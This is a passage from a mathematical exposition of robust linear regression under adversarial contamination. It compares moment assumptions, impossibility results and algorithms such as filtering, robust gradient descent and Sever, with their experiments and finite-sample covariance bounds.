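With dependent noise of finite variance and unbounded kurtosis, the solution is still identifiable, but the error is of order ε^(1/4) instead of √ε. This is because |E₁[r₁z; rest]| is at most σ₁ times the square root of E[z²; rest], and the deletion inequality bounds this product by (Cε)^(1/4) · σ₁s. No better order is possible in general. For example, suppose x is ±10 in one record out of 10,000 and ±1 otherwise, so that C is just under 2. In one world y is always 0. In the other y is 100 when x = 10, −100 when x = −10, and 0 otherwise. The best slopes are 0 and 0.099, and the mean squared residual is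 at most 1 in both worlds. So changing 0.01% of the records moves the slope by about ε^(1/4) = 0.1, which is ten times √ε.

Klivans and colleagues make no assumption about the kurtosis of the noise. Their error bound instead includes an extra term that depends on the noise's fourth moment, of order √ε · (E r⁴)^(1/2). The informal version of their main theorem omits the square root on E r⁴, but the lemma used to prove the theorem includes it, and the units would not match without it.

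Their proof compares losses instead of solutions. Schramm (2022) gives a compact version in *Lecture 8*, notes from a Stanford course. For any weight vector w, the mean squared residual under D₁ splits into two parts. The part shared with D₂ is at most the mean squared residual under D₂, and the rest is at most √ε times the square root of E₁(y − ⟨w, x⟩)⁴. Bounded fourth moments let us bound the last factor in terms of squared losses. Schramm points out that this needs the moment condition only for D₁, so the learner can search over any distribution near the observed data without checking its moments.

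The comparison is convenient but gives a weaker error bound. It shows that the squared loss exceeds the best possible by a fraction of order √ε. The excess squared loss is the square of the prediction-norm error, so that error is of order ε^(1/4)σ. Bakshi and Prasad get √ε in place of ε^(1/4) from the same moments because they also use the vanishing of the gradient at both solutions (step 2).

### Why bounded variance is not enough

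The earlier example, in which the inputs equal ±10, extends to every contamination level ε. This gives the simplest pair of distributions behind Bakshi and Prasad's result on bounded covariance. The single input x equals 1/√ε or −1/√ε, each with probability ε/2, and is 0 otherwise, so its variance is 1 for every ε. In one distribution y = x and in the other y = −x, both without noise.

The total variation distance between the two worlds is ε, but the correct predictions in them differ by 2x, which has a root mean square of 2. Once the adversary has made the worlds indistinguishable, any predictor the learner chooses has an error of at least 1 in one of them. Always predicting zero has an error of exactly 1, so the data cannot improve the learner's worst-case error.

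If ε falls from 1% to 0.01%, one record in 10,000 has an input of ±100, and the error is still at least 1. In the deletion inequality, C = 1/ε, so √(Cε) = 1 for every ε and the bound never becomes useful.

Bakshi and Prasad use a different distribution for the informative records. In their theorem, x is 0 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise follows Student's t with 2 + ε degrees of freedom. That t distribution has variance (2 + ε)/ε, so x has variance 2 + ε, and the predictions of y = x and y = −x differ by 2√(2 + ε) in root mean square. They note that the fourth moment of x is infinite. The failure occurs because no single C covers the inputs for all values of ε. Infinite moments are not the cause, since the simpler pair has finite fourth moments.

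The simpler pair, with inputs of ±10, is also the more convincing. At ε = 1%, the learner gets one record in every hundred wrong with this pair. The t distribution at the same ε has 2.01 degrees of freedom, and about half of its variance comes from values beyond roughly 10³⁰, so an error measured against that variance is mostly an error on inputs that no data set will ever contain.

Both of these examples have responses as extreme as their inputs and uninformative records with x = 0. An earlier lower bound by Klivans and colleagues has neither feature. Their construction uses two inputs. They draw α uniformly from [−1, 1] and set y = α, so the response is bounded. In a fraction 1 − η of the records, both inputs equal α. In the rest, one input is α and the other is α/√η. There are two possible distributions, which differ in which input is inflated. In one, it is the first input, so only the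 second always equals y and the correct weights are (0, 1). In the other, it is the second input, and the correct weights are (1, 0).

Most records contain two copies of α, and any weights that add up to 1 fit them. Only the rare records where the inputs differ show which input to use, and an adversary who corrupts a fraction η/2 of the data can make the two worlds look the same. For small η, even the weights that best compromise between the worlds have a mean squared error of about 1/15 in at least one of them, compared with 1/3 for always predicting zero. (The printed proof takes the minimum of the two errors, but it needs the maximum, because the weights (0, 1) have no error in the first world.) The problem comes from the difference between the inputs, which is zero in a fraction 1 − η of the records and has kurtosis 1.8/η. Bounding the response does not help, because the response does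 not show whether the inputs differ.

### What the impossibility result rules out

Bakshi and Prasad conclude that their theorem rules out any estimator that converges to the truth as the contaminated fraction ε goes to zero. This is correct for a uniform guarantee, meaning one error bound for all distributions with bounded covariance. For each ε, some pair of distributions makes the learner fail, but no single pair does so for every ε.

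Zhu and colleagues use the modulus of continuity of a class of distributions, which is the largest loss from using the best parameters for one member of the class on another member within distance 2ε. It bounds the error of a learner who picks the member closest to the observed distribution. For the class of distributions whose inputs have variance at most 1, the modulus does not shrink with ε.

For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the harm from losing a fraction ε of the data vanishes as ε goes to zero. Suppose the covariance matrix Σ is invertible, and let q = xᵀΣ⁻¹x, the squared length of x after rescaling every direction to variance 1. By Cauchy–Schwarz, ⟨v, x⟩² is at most q times the variance in direction v. So in every direction, the share of the variance that comes from an event A is at most E[q; A], the part of the average of q that comes from A. The average of q is the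 dimension d, which is finite, so this part goes to zero as the probability of A does. This is why the t distribution with three degrees of freedom loses 36% of its variance at ε = 1% but only 8% at ε = 0.01%, although its C is infinite.

For any fixed distribution, the harm vanishes as the contamination level goes to zero, but the rate depends on the distribution and can be arbitrarily slow. Suppose the contamination level is 0.01%. A feature that is active in 1% of records is safe, because the adversary can reach at most a hundredth of the active records. But the adversary can reach every active record of a feature that is active in only 0.01% of records, so that feature is not safe. The learner cannot determine the rate from the contaminated data, because the adversary would change the records that reveal it. A bound on C gives one rate for a whole class of distributions, so the learner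 does not need to estimate the rate from the data.

### Any moment above the second gives a rate

A weaker assumption than a fourth moment can fill the same gap. Suppose that for some p > 2 the inputs satisfy E|z|^p ≤ M(E z²)^(p/2) in every direction, with a fixed M. Hölder's inequality, which generalizes Cauchy–Schwarz to other powers, gives

E[z²; A] ≤ (E|z|^p)^(2/p) · ε^(1−2/p) ≤ M^(2/p) · ε^(1−2/p) · E z².

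At p = 4 this is the earlier bound √(Cε), with M = C. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the bound no longer depends on ε, which agrees with the impossibility result. For every p in between, the lost share still goes to zero as ε does, at a uniform rate, though that rate can be very slow.

| Moment p | Lost share is at most of order | Reduction in ε that halves the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | none is enough |
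| 2.1 | ε^0.048 | 2,097,152-fold |
| 2.5 | ε^(1/5) | 32-fold |
| 3 | ε^(1/3) | 8-fold |
| 4 | ε^(1/2) | 4-fold |
| 6 | ε^(2/3) | 2.8-fold |

The same replacement works in the comparison of two distributions. If the inputs and the residuals both have bounded p-th moments in this sense, Hölder's inequality in step 5 gives an error of order ε^(1−2/p), even when the noise depends on x. Bakshi and Prasad state this for even p ≥ 4, which suits their polynomial-based algorithm, but the inequality holds for any real p > 2. Identifiability does not require a bounded moment above the second. If the inputs are rescaled to variance 1 in every direction, a uniform bound on the average of z² log(1 + z²) still makes the lost share vanish as ε goes to 0, at a rate of order 1/log(1/ε).

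Estimating a mean requires only half as many bounded moments as regression. In *Resilience*, Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant show that if the k-th moments are bounded, deleting a fraction ε of the data moves the mean by at most order ε^(1−1/k). With k = 2 this is √ε, so bounded variance is enough for means. Regression depends on the average of z², and if z has p bounded moments, z² has only p/2. Putting k = p/2 into the formula gives the exponent 1 − 2/p, and the requirement k > 1 becomes p > 2.

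Many theorems assume four bounded moments to bound the variance of the gradients; 2.1 moments would be enough for identifiability.

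## How fourth moments bound the variance of gradients

Algorithms that are fast enough for real data look for outliers among the gradients of the individual records instead of searching over distributions, so the clean gradients must not be too spread out. The gradient of the squared loss is quadratic in the input, so its variance depends on the input's fourth moments, which is why the theorems assume that these are bounded.

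### The variance of a clean gradient

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound on this variance, assuming that the noise e is independent of the inputs and has mean zero and variance at most ξ. The inputs have variance at most σ² in every direction and satisfy the absolute form of the fourth-moment condition, E⟨v, x⟩⁴ ≤ Cσ⁴ for every unit vector v. The loss is (y − ⟨w, x⟩)², without the factor ½, so the gradients are twice as large as in the earlier examples. The current error in the weights is δ = w* − w.

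1. The residual of a clean record is e + ⟨δ, x⟩, so its gradient is g = −2(e + ⟨δ, x⟩)x.
2. The noise averages out, so the mean of g is −2Σδ.
3. For a unit vector v, the mean of ⟨v, g⟩² is 4E[e²⟨v, x⟩²] + 8E[e⟨δ, x⟩⟨v, x⟩²] + 4E[⟨δ, x⟩²⟨v, x⟩²]. The middle term is zero because e has mean zero and is independent of x. For the same reason, the first term equals 4E[e²] · E⟨v, x⟩², which is at most 4σ²ξ.
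4. Subtracting the squared mean, 4(vᵀΣδ)², gives the variance. This subtraction can only lower the result, so an upper bound can leave it out.
5. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[⟨δ, x⟩²⟨v, x⟩²] ≤ √(E⟨δ, x⟩⁴ · E⟨v, x⟩⁴) ≤ Cσ⁴‖δ‖².

Together these steps give

Var⟨v, g⟩ ≤ 4σ²ξ + 4Cσ⁴‖w − w*‖².

The first term comes from the noise. It is the same at every w and needs only second moments of the inputs. The second term grows with the squared distance from w to the true parameter w*, and it is the only one that involves fourth moments. No derivation could avoid them, because if the fourth moment along δ is infinite, the variance of the gradients in that direction is infinite at every w except w*.

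With a single input of variance 1 and the loss ½(y − wx)², the variance of the gradient is exactly ξ + (C − 1)δ². For a ±1 coin flip this is ξ, however wrong the slope is. For a normal input it is ξ + 2δ², and for an input that is ±10 in 1% of records and 0 otherwise, it is ξ + 99δ². If the slope in this last case is too small by 1 and there is no noise, the gradient is 0 in 99% of records and −100 in the rest. The records at −100 are clean and hold all the information about the slope, but they look just like a cluster planted by an adversary.

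### Robust mean estimation and the filter

Gradient descent improves w by repeatedly moving against the average gradient. Good methods exist for estimating a mean, such as this average, from contaminated data. The University of Washington lecture notes *Robust optimization* (2025), subtitled "aka robust mean estimation is all you need", apply these methods almost unchanged to regression and classification.

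If the clean points have variance at most s² in every direction, the best possible error is of order s√ε. To see why the error cannot be smaller, suppose a quantity equals s/√ε with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its variance is just under s² and its mean is s√ε. An adversary who changes the nonzero values to 0 leaves a data set of zeros, which a quantity that is always 0 would also produce.

In many dimensions, even getting close to this error is difficult. The textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation* illustrates the problem with points about √d from their mean, as in normal data with identity covariance. Outliers at that distance can't be identified by distance alone, but if they all sit in roughly the same place, they can shift the mean by ε√d. With d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, the shift is 1, ten times √ε. The chapter's solution works because a good estimate of the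 mean does not require finding every outlier. Outliers scattered in random directions are hard to find, but they mostly cancel in the average. If they lie in the same direction, they shift the mean but also raise the variance in that direction, here from 1 to about 100.

The University of Washington notes on spectral signatures make the connection between the shift and the variance exact. Let μ be the mean of the n clean points before the adversary acts, and let s² be their largest variance in any direction. Let μ̂ and λ be the mean and the largest variance of the n points the learner sees, and let Δ = μ̂ − μ. Then ‖Δ‖² is the average of ⟨Δ, X − μ⟩ over the observed points X. Over the original clean points this average is zero, so only the points that the adversary planted or deleted matter:

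‖Δ‖² = (1/n) Σ_planted ⟨Δ, X − μ⟩ − (1/n) Σ_deleted ⟨Δ, X − μ⟩.

By Cauchy–Schwarz, the deleted points contribute at most √ε · s‖Δ‖. For the planted points, replace X − μ by (X − μ̂) + Δ. The first part contributes at most √(ελ) · ‖Δ‖ and the second at most ε‖Δ‖². Rearranging gives

‖Δ‖ ≤ √ε · (s + √λ)/(1 − ε).

The notes prove a version for weighted points, with √2 · s in place of s. The learner can compute λ from the data. If λ is small, the observed mean is close to the clean one. If λ is large, the learner can look for outliers along the direction of greatest variance.

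University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025) uses this inequality to build a simple randomized filter whose error is of order √ε. The filter that Diakonikolas and colleagues use projects all points onto the direction of greatest variance. The score of a point is the squared distance of its projection from the average projection. If the average score is below a fixed multiple of s², the filter stops. Otherwise it draws a threshold at random between 0 and the largest score and deletes every point whose score reaches the threshold, so the probability of deleting a point is proportional to its score. (The printed pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of s, but the argument works only with the average score and s².)

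The filter also deletes clean points, but not many. While the average score is above the stopping level, the planted points account for at least half of the total score, so each round deletes on average at least as many planted points as clean ones. The number of planted points still in the sample plus the number of clean points deleted therefore does not grow on average. This sum starts at no more than εn, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. In that case the filter deletes at most 11εn points in total. The proof also requires two thirds of the sample to survive, so with these constants it covers contamination of up to about 3%.

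### Why the error shrinks and where it stops

Suppose the covariance matrix of the inputs is the identity, and use the loss with the factor ½. The average clean gradient at w is then w − w*, and a step of size 1 against the exact average would reach w* at once. With a robust estimate of the average, the step misses w* by the error of that estimate, which is of order √ε times the standard deviation of the gradients. Let r be the distance from w to w*. With all unnamed constants set to 1, the variance bound gives

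r²(next) ≤ ε(ξ + Cr²) = εξ + Cε · r².

Each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by Cε and adds εξ. If Cε is below 1, the bound converges to εξ/(1 − Cε). The table shows the result for 1% contamination and a starting error of 10√ξ, where √ξ is the standard deviation of the noise.

| C | Factor per step, Cε | Squared error settles at | Error settles at | Steps until the squared error is within 10% of its limit |
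|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.0103ξ | 0.10√ξ | 4 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.02ξ | 0.14√ξ | 16 |
| 100 | 1 | no limit | no limit | never |

As C increases, the limit rises slowly at first and then very fast. It is 0.1ξ at C = 90 and ξ at C = 99. At C = 100, the bound on the squared error grows by 0.01ξ with every step.

For the feature that is active in 1% of records, where C is 100, the divergence reflects a real obstacle, because the adversary can rewrite every informative record. The bound is equally useless for Student's t with three degrees of freedom, where C is infinite, but that may be a limitation of the proof method, since deleting 1% of the records removes only 36% of the variance.

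Actual constants are larger than 1, which lowers the threshold. If the error of the mean estimator is three times √ε times the standard deviation, the factor per step is 9Cε. At 1% contamination, the argument fails once C exceeds 11. For normal inputs the argument still works, but the error settles at 0.35√ξ instead of 0.10√ξ.

### Robust gradient descent

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues developed this scheme for Huber contamination and for heavy-tailed data in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* (2018). Their algorithm has four steps.

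1. Split the sample into as many batches as there will be iterations.
2. At the current w, compute the gradient of every record in the next batch.
3. Estimate the mean of these gradients with a robust method.
4. Move w against the estimate by a fixed step size. If the new w lies outside the set of allowed weights, replace it with the nearest allowed point.

The mean estimator's guarantee requires the records to be independent of the current w, so each iteration uses a fresh batch. Prasad and colleagues regard splitting the data this way as a convenience for the proof and think a more complex argument could probably avoid it.

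Their convergence theorem covers covariance matrices Σ other than the identity. Let τ_ℓ and τ_u be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ, and suppose the estimated gradient is off by at most α‖w − w*‖ + β. With step size 2/(τ_ℓ + τ_u), an exact gradient step multiplies the distance to w* by at most (τ_u − τ_ℓ)/(τ_u + τ_ℓ). The estimation error adds at most the step size times α‖w − w*‖ + β. If α < τ_ℓ, each step therefore shrinks the distance whenever it exceeds β/(τ_ℓ − α).

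The variance bound makes α of order √(Cε) · τ_u, so α < τ_ℓ requires √(Cε) to be below a constant times τ_ℓ/τ_u. If the largest eigenvalue is ten times the smallest, the tolerable contamination is a hundredth of what it is for the identity matrix. Diakonikolas and colleagues' condition on the smallest eigenvalue is the same inequality with σ = 1. Prasad and colleagues' limit has an extra factor of log d in the denominator, which comes from their mean estimator.

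The algorithm needs several steps because the error bound for a single step from w = 0 grows with the size of w*. When the covariance is the identity, w* equals E[xy], so the learner could estimate it by robustly estimating the mean of xy once. This "plug-in" estimator amounts to a single step from zero, where the gradient is −xy and its spread depends on the size of w*. For normal inputs and noise of variance 1, Prasad and colleagues prove an error bound for this estimator proportional to √(1 + 2‖w*‖²). Further steps remove the dependence on w* because the gradients become less spread out as w approaches w*.

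The algorithm can fail if it starts too far from the true parameter. Prasad and colleagues give a contamination level, which depends on the starting point, above which it fails with any gradient estimator. In their simulations, the algorithm stayed at its starting point when contamination was high enough.

They also compared the method with least squares, the Huber loss, the plug-in estimator and two methods that search for a consistent subset of the records. The clean inputs were normally distributed, and 10% of the records had response 0 and inputs with a standard deviation d times as large. The error of robust gradient descent stayed near 0.1 as d grew, while all the other methods got worse. This is a fairly easy test, because the planted inputs were about d times as long as the clean ones and a cutoff on length would have caught them. In a second test, they reconstructed photographs of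 faces partly covered by blocks. The method's root mean squared error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for least squares, 0.13 for the best competing method and 0.05 for the best possible reconstruction. The covered pixels were responses, so the inputs in this test were not corrupted.

### Where the eighth moments come from

The theorem of Prasad and colleagues for regression under contamination assumes bounded eighth moments of the inputs and bounded fourth moments of the noise because of its mean estimator, which they adapted from work by Lai, Rao and Vempala. The estimator first discards the points outside the smallest ball that holds roughly a 1 − ε fraction of them. It then computes the covariance matrix of the remaining points and splits the space into two halves, one spanned by the directions with the largest variance and the other by the rest. In the low-variance half, outliers cannot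 shift the mean much, so the estimator uses the ordinary average. In the high-variance half, it repeats the whole procedure until one dimension is left. This takes about log₂ d halvings, and the error bound has a factor of √(log d).

The guarantee for this estimator requires its points to have bounded fourth moments. Here the points are gradients, which are quadratic in x, so their fourth moments involve the eighth moments of x:

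E⟨v, g⟩⁴ = E[(e + ⟨δ, x⟩)⁴⟨v, x⟩⁴], with the loss ½(y − ⟨w, x⟩)².

A bounded eighth moment is a much stronger assumption than a bounded fourth moment. Student's t has a finite fourth moment with more than four degrees of freedom, but a finite eighth moment only with more than eight. The ratio of the eighth moment to the fourth power of the variance is 105 for a normal input, 2,520 for a Laplace input and a million for the ±1 feature that is active in 1% of records. The corresponding values of C are 3, 6 and 100.

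Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a variant of gradient descent that needs only four bounded moments of the inputs, not eight. It runs a filter at every step, and the filter only requires the clean gradients to have bounded variance. Prasad and colleagues also need only four moments when the data are heavy-tailed but not contaminated. For such data, they divide the gradients into a small number of blocks, average each block and take the point with the smallest total distance to the block averages. This "geometric median of means" only requires the gradients to have finite variance, so the theorem assumes bounded fourth moments of the inputs and a finite variance of the noise.

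### Sever

Filtering at every gradient step is slow because each step must process the whole data set. Diakonikolas and colleagues found that when the algorithm kept a record of the points it had already deleted, most filtering rounds removed nothing. Their main algorithm, Sever, therefore filters only after it has fitted a model.

1. Fit the model to the current data with any standard method, such as least squares.
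2. Compute the gradient of each record's loss at the fitted weights and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each record by the square of its gradient's projection onto that direction.
5. Apply the filter to the scores. If it deletes any records, return to step 1. Otherwise report the fitted weights.

The method works because the gradients of all the records sum to zero at a least-squares fit. If planted records have pulled the fit away from the truth, the clean gradients have a nonzero sum, and the planted gradients must cancel it. Since there are few planted records, their gradients have to be large and point in a common direction, which the filter can detect.

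In the earlier five-point example, replacing (0, 0.1) with (10, −5000) moved the least-squares slope from 1 to −454.45. The table shows the residuals and gradients at that slope, along with the probability that the filter deletes each point.

| Point | Residual | Gradient | Probability of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1.9) | −911 | −1,822 | 16% |
| (−1, −1.2) | −456 | −456 | 1% |
| (1, 0.8) | 455 | −455 | 1% |
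| (2, 2.1) | 911 | −1,822 | 16% |
| (10, −5000) | −455 | 4,555 | 100% |

Two of the clean points have residuals twice as large as the planted point's. But the planted point has by far the largest gradient, because it must balance the gradients of the other four. The filter always deletes the point with the highest score, so it always deletes the planted point, and it deletes 0.34 clean points on average. If all four clean points remain, the next fit has a slope of 1.

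When Sever stops, the remaining gradients have a small variance and an average of zero, so by the inequality for robust means the average clean gradient is also small. With identity covariance and the constants again set to 1, this gives r ≤ √(ε(ξ + Cr²)), which rearranges to r² ≤ εξ/(1 − Cε). This is the same limit as for robust gradient descent, although Sever reaches it without robust gradient steps.

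The filter's stopping level depends on the variance of the clean gradients, which depends on the unknown distance r. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore run Sever repeatedly. The user first specifies a ball that contains w*, and the variance bound gives a stopping level that is valid throughout the ball. The first run places w* in a smaller ball, which allows a lower stopping level for the next run. The number of runs grows only logarithmically with the size of the first ball.

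The full regression theorem requires a sample of order d⁵/ε². It also requires a single set of clean records whose gradients behave well at every w, whereas the variant that filters at every step can use a different set for each w. In return, Sever usually needs to run the standard fitting method only a few times, and it can do so with existing optimized software. The general guarantee also covers non-convex losses, but there it ensures only a point where the average clean gradient is small, which may not be a good solution.

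### Sever's experiments

In 2019, Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring records in a fixed number of rounds. This version has no stopping level, so it can be run without knowing the variance of the gradients, but the proofs do not apply to it.

The regression experiment used a drug-discovery data set with 410 features, 3,084 training records and 1,000 test records. The task was to predict protein activity. The base method was ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The attack was meant to make the fitted weights zero. Every planted record had a negative response and nearly the same input, which was proportional to the sum of yx over the real records. In the basic form of the attack, the planted records cancel this sum exactly, so the fit predicts 0 for every input. The experimenters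 then adjusted the size of the planted inputs and responses to mislead the competing defences.

Most of those defences also removed the highest-scoring records and refitted, but they scored records by the length of the input, the loss or the length of the gradient. When outliers equalled 10% of the clean data, Sever's mean squared test error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives and 1.23 on uncorrupted data. Sever's advantage over the best alternative was modest and appeared only above about 5.5% contamination. Most of the alternatives did worse than removing nothing, because they mainly deleted good records, which gave the outliers more influence. When the experimenters tuned the attack against Sever instead, Sever's error remained fairly small.

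At low contamination, all the methods had a lower error than the ordinary fit on the uncorrupted data. Diakonikolas and colleagues suggest that the data set contained a few natural outliers, which every method removed.

The second experiment classified emails from the Enron corporation as spam or not, with 4,137 training emails and 5,116 features. The base method was a support vector machine, whose hinge-loss gradients grow only linearly with the input, so the experiment tests the filter but not the fourth-moment condition. The experimenters tried 96 settings of attacks from earlier work on defeating outlier detectors. With 1% contamination, Sever's error under the worst attack was 7.34%, compared with 13.43% to 20.48% for the alternatives. The error without outliers was 3%.

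With 3% contamination, the worst error rose to 13.53%. The error was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but much higher in the other six. In those six, some planted emails were on the correct side of the fitted boundary after the first round, so their loss and gradients were zero and the filter could not detect them. After Sever removed other outliers and refitted the model, those emails ended up on the wrong side and received high scores. The original experiment stopped after two rounds. With a third, the error was at most 7.4% in all six attacks.

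Diakonikolas and colleagues say that the main assumption behind Sever, a small top singular value of the gradient matrix, appeared to hold on their data sets. They add that real data often have a few large singular values and many small ones. The clean gradients then vary a lot in a few directions and little in the others, which is a problem for a filter with a single stopping level. Suppose the variance is 100 in one direction and 1 in all the others. The stopping level has to allow for a variance of 100, so at 1% contamination the error bound, with constants set to 1, is √0.01 · 10 = 1 in every direction. A level suited to the low-variance directions would give a bound of 0.1 there. Diakonikolas and colleagues wanted a version of Sever that could take advantage of this structure.

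### Newton steps and momentum

Two later papers keep the robust gradient estimates but change how the algorithm updates its parameters. *Robust empirical risk minimization via Newton's method* (Ioannou, Pydi and Loh, 2023) also uses second derivatives. *On the Benefits of Accelerated Optimization in Robust and Private Estimation* (Marchis and Loh, 2025) speeds up the descent, for instance with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. In both papers, the moment assumptions on the inputs still depend on the mean estimator.

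| Method | Type of data | Moments of the gradients | Moments of the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sever, or a filter at every step | strong contamination | 2 | 4 |
| Robust gradient descent | Huber contamination | 4 | 8 |
| Robust gradient descent with median of means | heavy tails, no contamination | 2 | 4 |
| Robust Newton's method | Huber contamination | 4 | 8 |
| Momentum with median of means | heavy tails, no contamination | 2 | 4 |

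Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For least squares, each record's Hessian is xxᵀ, which is quadratic in x, like the gradient. Ioannou and colleagues flatten this d × d matrix into a vector and estimate its mean with the same estimator that Prasad and colleagues use for gradients, so they again need eighth moments.

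Once the algorithm is near the solution, the number of steps grows like log log(1/ε), compared with log(1/ε) for gradient descent. But the error is of order d√(ε log d), which is d times larger than for robust gradient descent. The extra factor appears because the entries of xxᵀ can vary together. It disappears if, for example, every set of four features is mutually independent. Each step also takes time of order d⁶ instead of d³. For well-conditioned regression, gradient descent needs only a few steps anyway, so the faster convergence doesn't justify the larger error and slower steps.

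Marchis and Loh study faster descent for protecting the privacy of individual records and for robustness. Their robustness results are mainly for heavy-tailed data and use the median of means. For regression, they prove an error bound of the same order with momentum as without it, and momentum reduces the number of steps only by a constant factor. Their theorem requires the largest eigenvalue of Σ to be less than 1.76 times the smallest. It also limits the batch size to at most a constant times d, up to a logarithmic factor, so its error bound does not go to zero as the amount of data grows.

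They find a larger benefit for the Frank–Wolfe method, which keeps the weights inside a bounded set by moving towards a chosen point of that set at each step. For a fixed number of features and a well-conditioned covariance matrix, acceleration reduces the error from order n^(−1/6) to order n^(−1/5), ignoring logarithms, because the accelerated method needs fewer steps and so has more data for each gradient estimate. Both rates are slower than the n^(−1/2) of robust gradient descent on the same kind of data.

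## What fourth moments give with a finite sample

The bound on the variance of the gradients concerns averages over the whole clean distribution, but an algorithm has only n points. It measures the spread of the inputs with the sample covariance matrix Σ̂, the average of xxᵀ over those points. In a direction v, this spread is the average of ⟨v, x⟩². If that average is far too small, the sample holds little information about the weights in that direction. If it is far too large, a few clean points dominate the average and look like planted ones. When the inputs have bounded fourth moments, a sample of order d points is enough to prevent averages that are far too small, but not ones that are far too large.

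### Why the sample variance is rarely too small

If a direction v is scaled so that the projection z = ⟨v, x⟩ has variance 1, the average of z² over n points has variance at most (C − 1)/n. With C = 3 and n = 1,000, the average exceeds 1.5 with probability at most 0.8%, by Chebyshev's inequality. No argument that uses only C can give a much smaller bound, because C = 3 allows inputs with z² = 500 to occur eight times in a million. A sample of 1,000 points contains such an input with probability about 0.8%, and one is enough to add 0.5 to the average.

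No single point can do comparable damage downwards, because z² is never negative. A point with z = 0 lowers the average by only 1/n. To turn this into a bound, use e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u²/2 for u ≥ 0, which gives E e^(−λz²) ≤ 1 − λ + λ²C/2 for every λ > 0. Multiplying over the n points and choosing λ = t/C gives

P(average of z² ≤ 1 − t) ≤ e^(−nt²/(2C)).

With C = 3 and n = 1,000, the average falls below 0.5 with probability less than one in 10¹⁸. For a feature active in a fraction p of the records, C = 1/p and the exponent is −np·t²/2, so for a given t the bound depends only on np, the expected number of active records.

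A learner needs this in every direction at once. Oliveira (2013), in *The lower tail of random quadratic forms*, proved that with probability at least 1 − τ, every direction v satisfies

average of ⟨v, x⟩² ≥ (1 − 7√(C(d + 2 log(2/τ))/n)) · E⟨v, x⟩².

So a sample size n of order Cd is enough. No bound can have a better dependence on d, because with fewer than d points some direction is orthogonal to all of them and has a sample variance of zero. The constant is loose, though. To guarantee that the sample variance is at least half the true variance for normal inputs, the theorem requires about 588 points per dimension, while about 12 are enough in practice when d is large. The theorem compares the sample variance with the true variance in each direction, so the guarantee is as strong in directions of small variance as in the others.

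To pass from one direction to all of them, Oliveira rescales the inputs to identity covariance and averages the sample variance over directions drawn from a normal distribution with mean v and covariance I/d. The usual method, which checks a fine grid of directions and then argues that nearby directions behave alike, needs an upper bound on the sample variance, and none is available here. The average equals the sample variance along v plus tr(Σ̂)/d, and it concentrates in all directions simultaneously, with a loss of d/2 in the exponent. To control the trace, the proof shrinks very long inputs. Shrinking can only lower the sample variance, so a lower bound for the shrunken data also holds for the original data.

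On clean data, least squares needs nothing more from the inputs. Its error is

ŵ − w* = Σ̂⁻¹ · (1/n) Σ eᵢxᵢ.

If the sample variance is at least 1 − t times the true variance in every direction, the prediction-norm error is at most 1/(1 − t) times the length of (1/n) Σ eᵢΣ^(−1/2)xᵢ. For independent noise of variance σ², the mean square of that length is σ²d/n, the usual error of least squares. Oliveira believed this was the first finite-sample bound of the right order that assumed only finitely many moments of the inputs and responses.

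### How one clean point can inflate the sample variance

Rescale the inputs so that Σ is the identity. The squared length of x is the sum of the squared features, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

E‖x‖⁴ = Σⱼₖ E xⱼ²xₖ² ≤ Σⱼₖ √(E xⱼ⁴ · E xₖ⁴) ≤ Cd².

When the inputs have identity covariance and E‖x‖⁴ ≤ Cd², Markov's inequality shows that ‖x‖² exceeds s with probability at most Cd²/s². A sample of n points therefore contains on average at most one with ‖x‖² above d√(Cn). The typical squared length is d, so the bound allows a clean point with √(Cn) times the typical squared length. For a general covariance matrix Σ, (tr Σ)² replaces d² in these bounds.

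Such points can really occur. Let g be a list of d independent fair ±1 coins, so that ‖g‖² is always d. Let x = g with probability 1 − 1/n, and x = n^(1/4) · g with probability 1/n. The variance in every direction is 1 + 1/√n − 1/n, which is close to 1. The fourth moments grow by a factor of 2 − 1/n, so C stays below 6 for every n and d. With probability of at least 63%, the sample contains a stretched point, whose squared length is d√n. In its own direction that point alone contributes

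d√n / n = d/√n

to the sample variance. With d = 10,000 and n = 100,000, this is about 32, although the true variance is about 1. The contribution falls to 1 only at n = d², which here is a hundred million points.

The inflated variance matters for methods that search for outliers among the inputs or gradients, because their error bounds grow with the standard deviation of the clean sample. Here the sample's standard deviation is more than five times that of the distribution. Lower bounds on the sample variance are unaffected, since a point with a large norm only adds to it.

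The distribution in this example changes with n, but the upper bound can also fail for a fixed distribution. Oliveira remarks that multiplying an input vector by an independent standard normal number may be enough to make it fail. If the original vector is normal, the product has C = 9. The largest squared multiplier among n samples is about 2 log n, so the longest input contributes about 2(d/n) log n to the sample variance in its own direction. If n is a fixed multiple of d, this contribution grows without limit as n increases.

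The features in both examples become large together, but independent features with kurtosis κ do not. The variance of ‖x‖² is then only d(κ − 1), and the largest squared length among n points typically exceeds the average by at most about √(nd(κ − 1)). After division by n, this excess is of order √(d/n), small once n is a large multiple of d. Abdalla and Zhivotovskiy (2022), in *Covariance Estimation*, recall Bai and Yin's classical theorem that if the features are independent and identically distributed with finite fourth moments, the largest deviation of the sample variance from 1 approaches 2√(d/n) + d/n as n and d grow in proportion.

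### Removing or shrinking long points

An obvious repair is to discard every point longer than some cutoff α. This also discards real variance, but the deletion inequality limits the loss to a share √(CP) of the variance in any direction, where P is the probability that a point is longer than α. By Markov's inequality, P is at most Cd²/α⁴, so the lost share is at most

√(C · Cd²/α⁴) = Cd/α².

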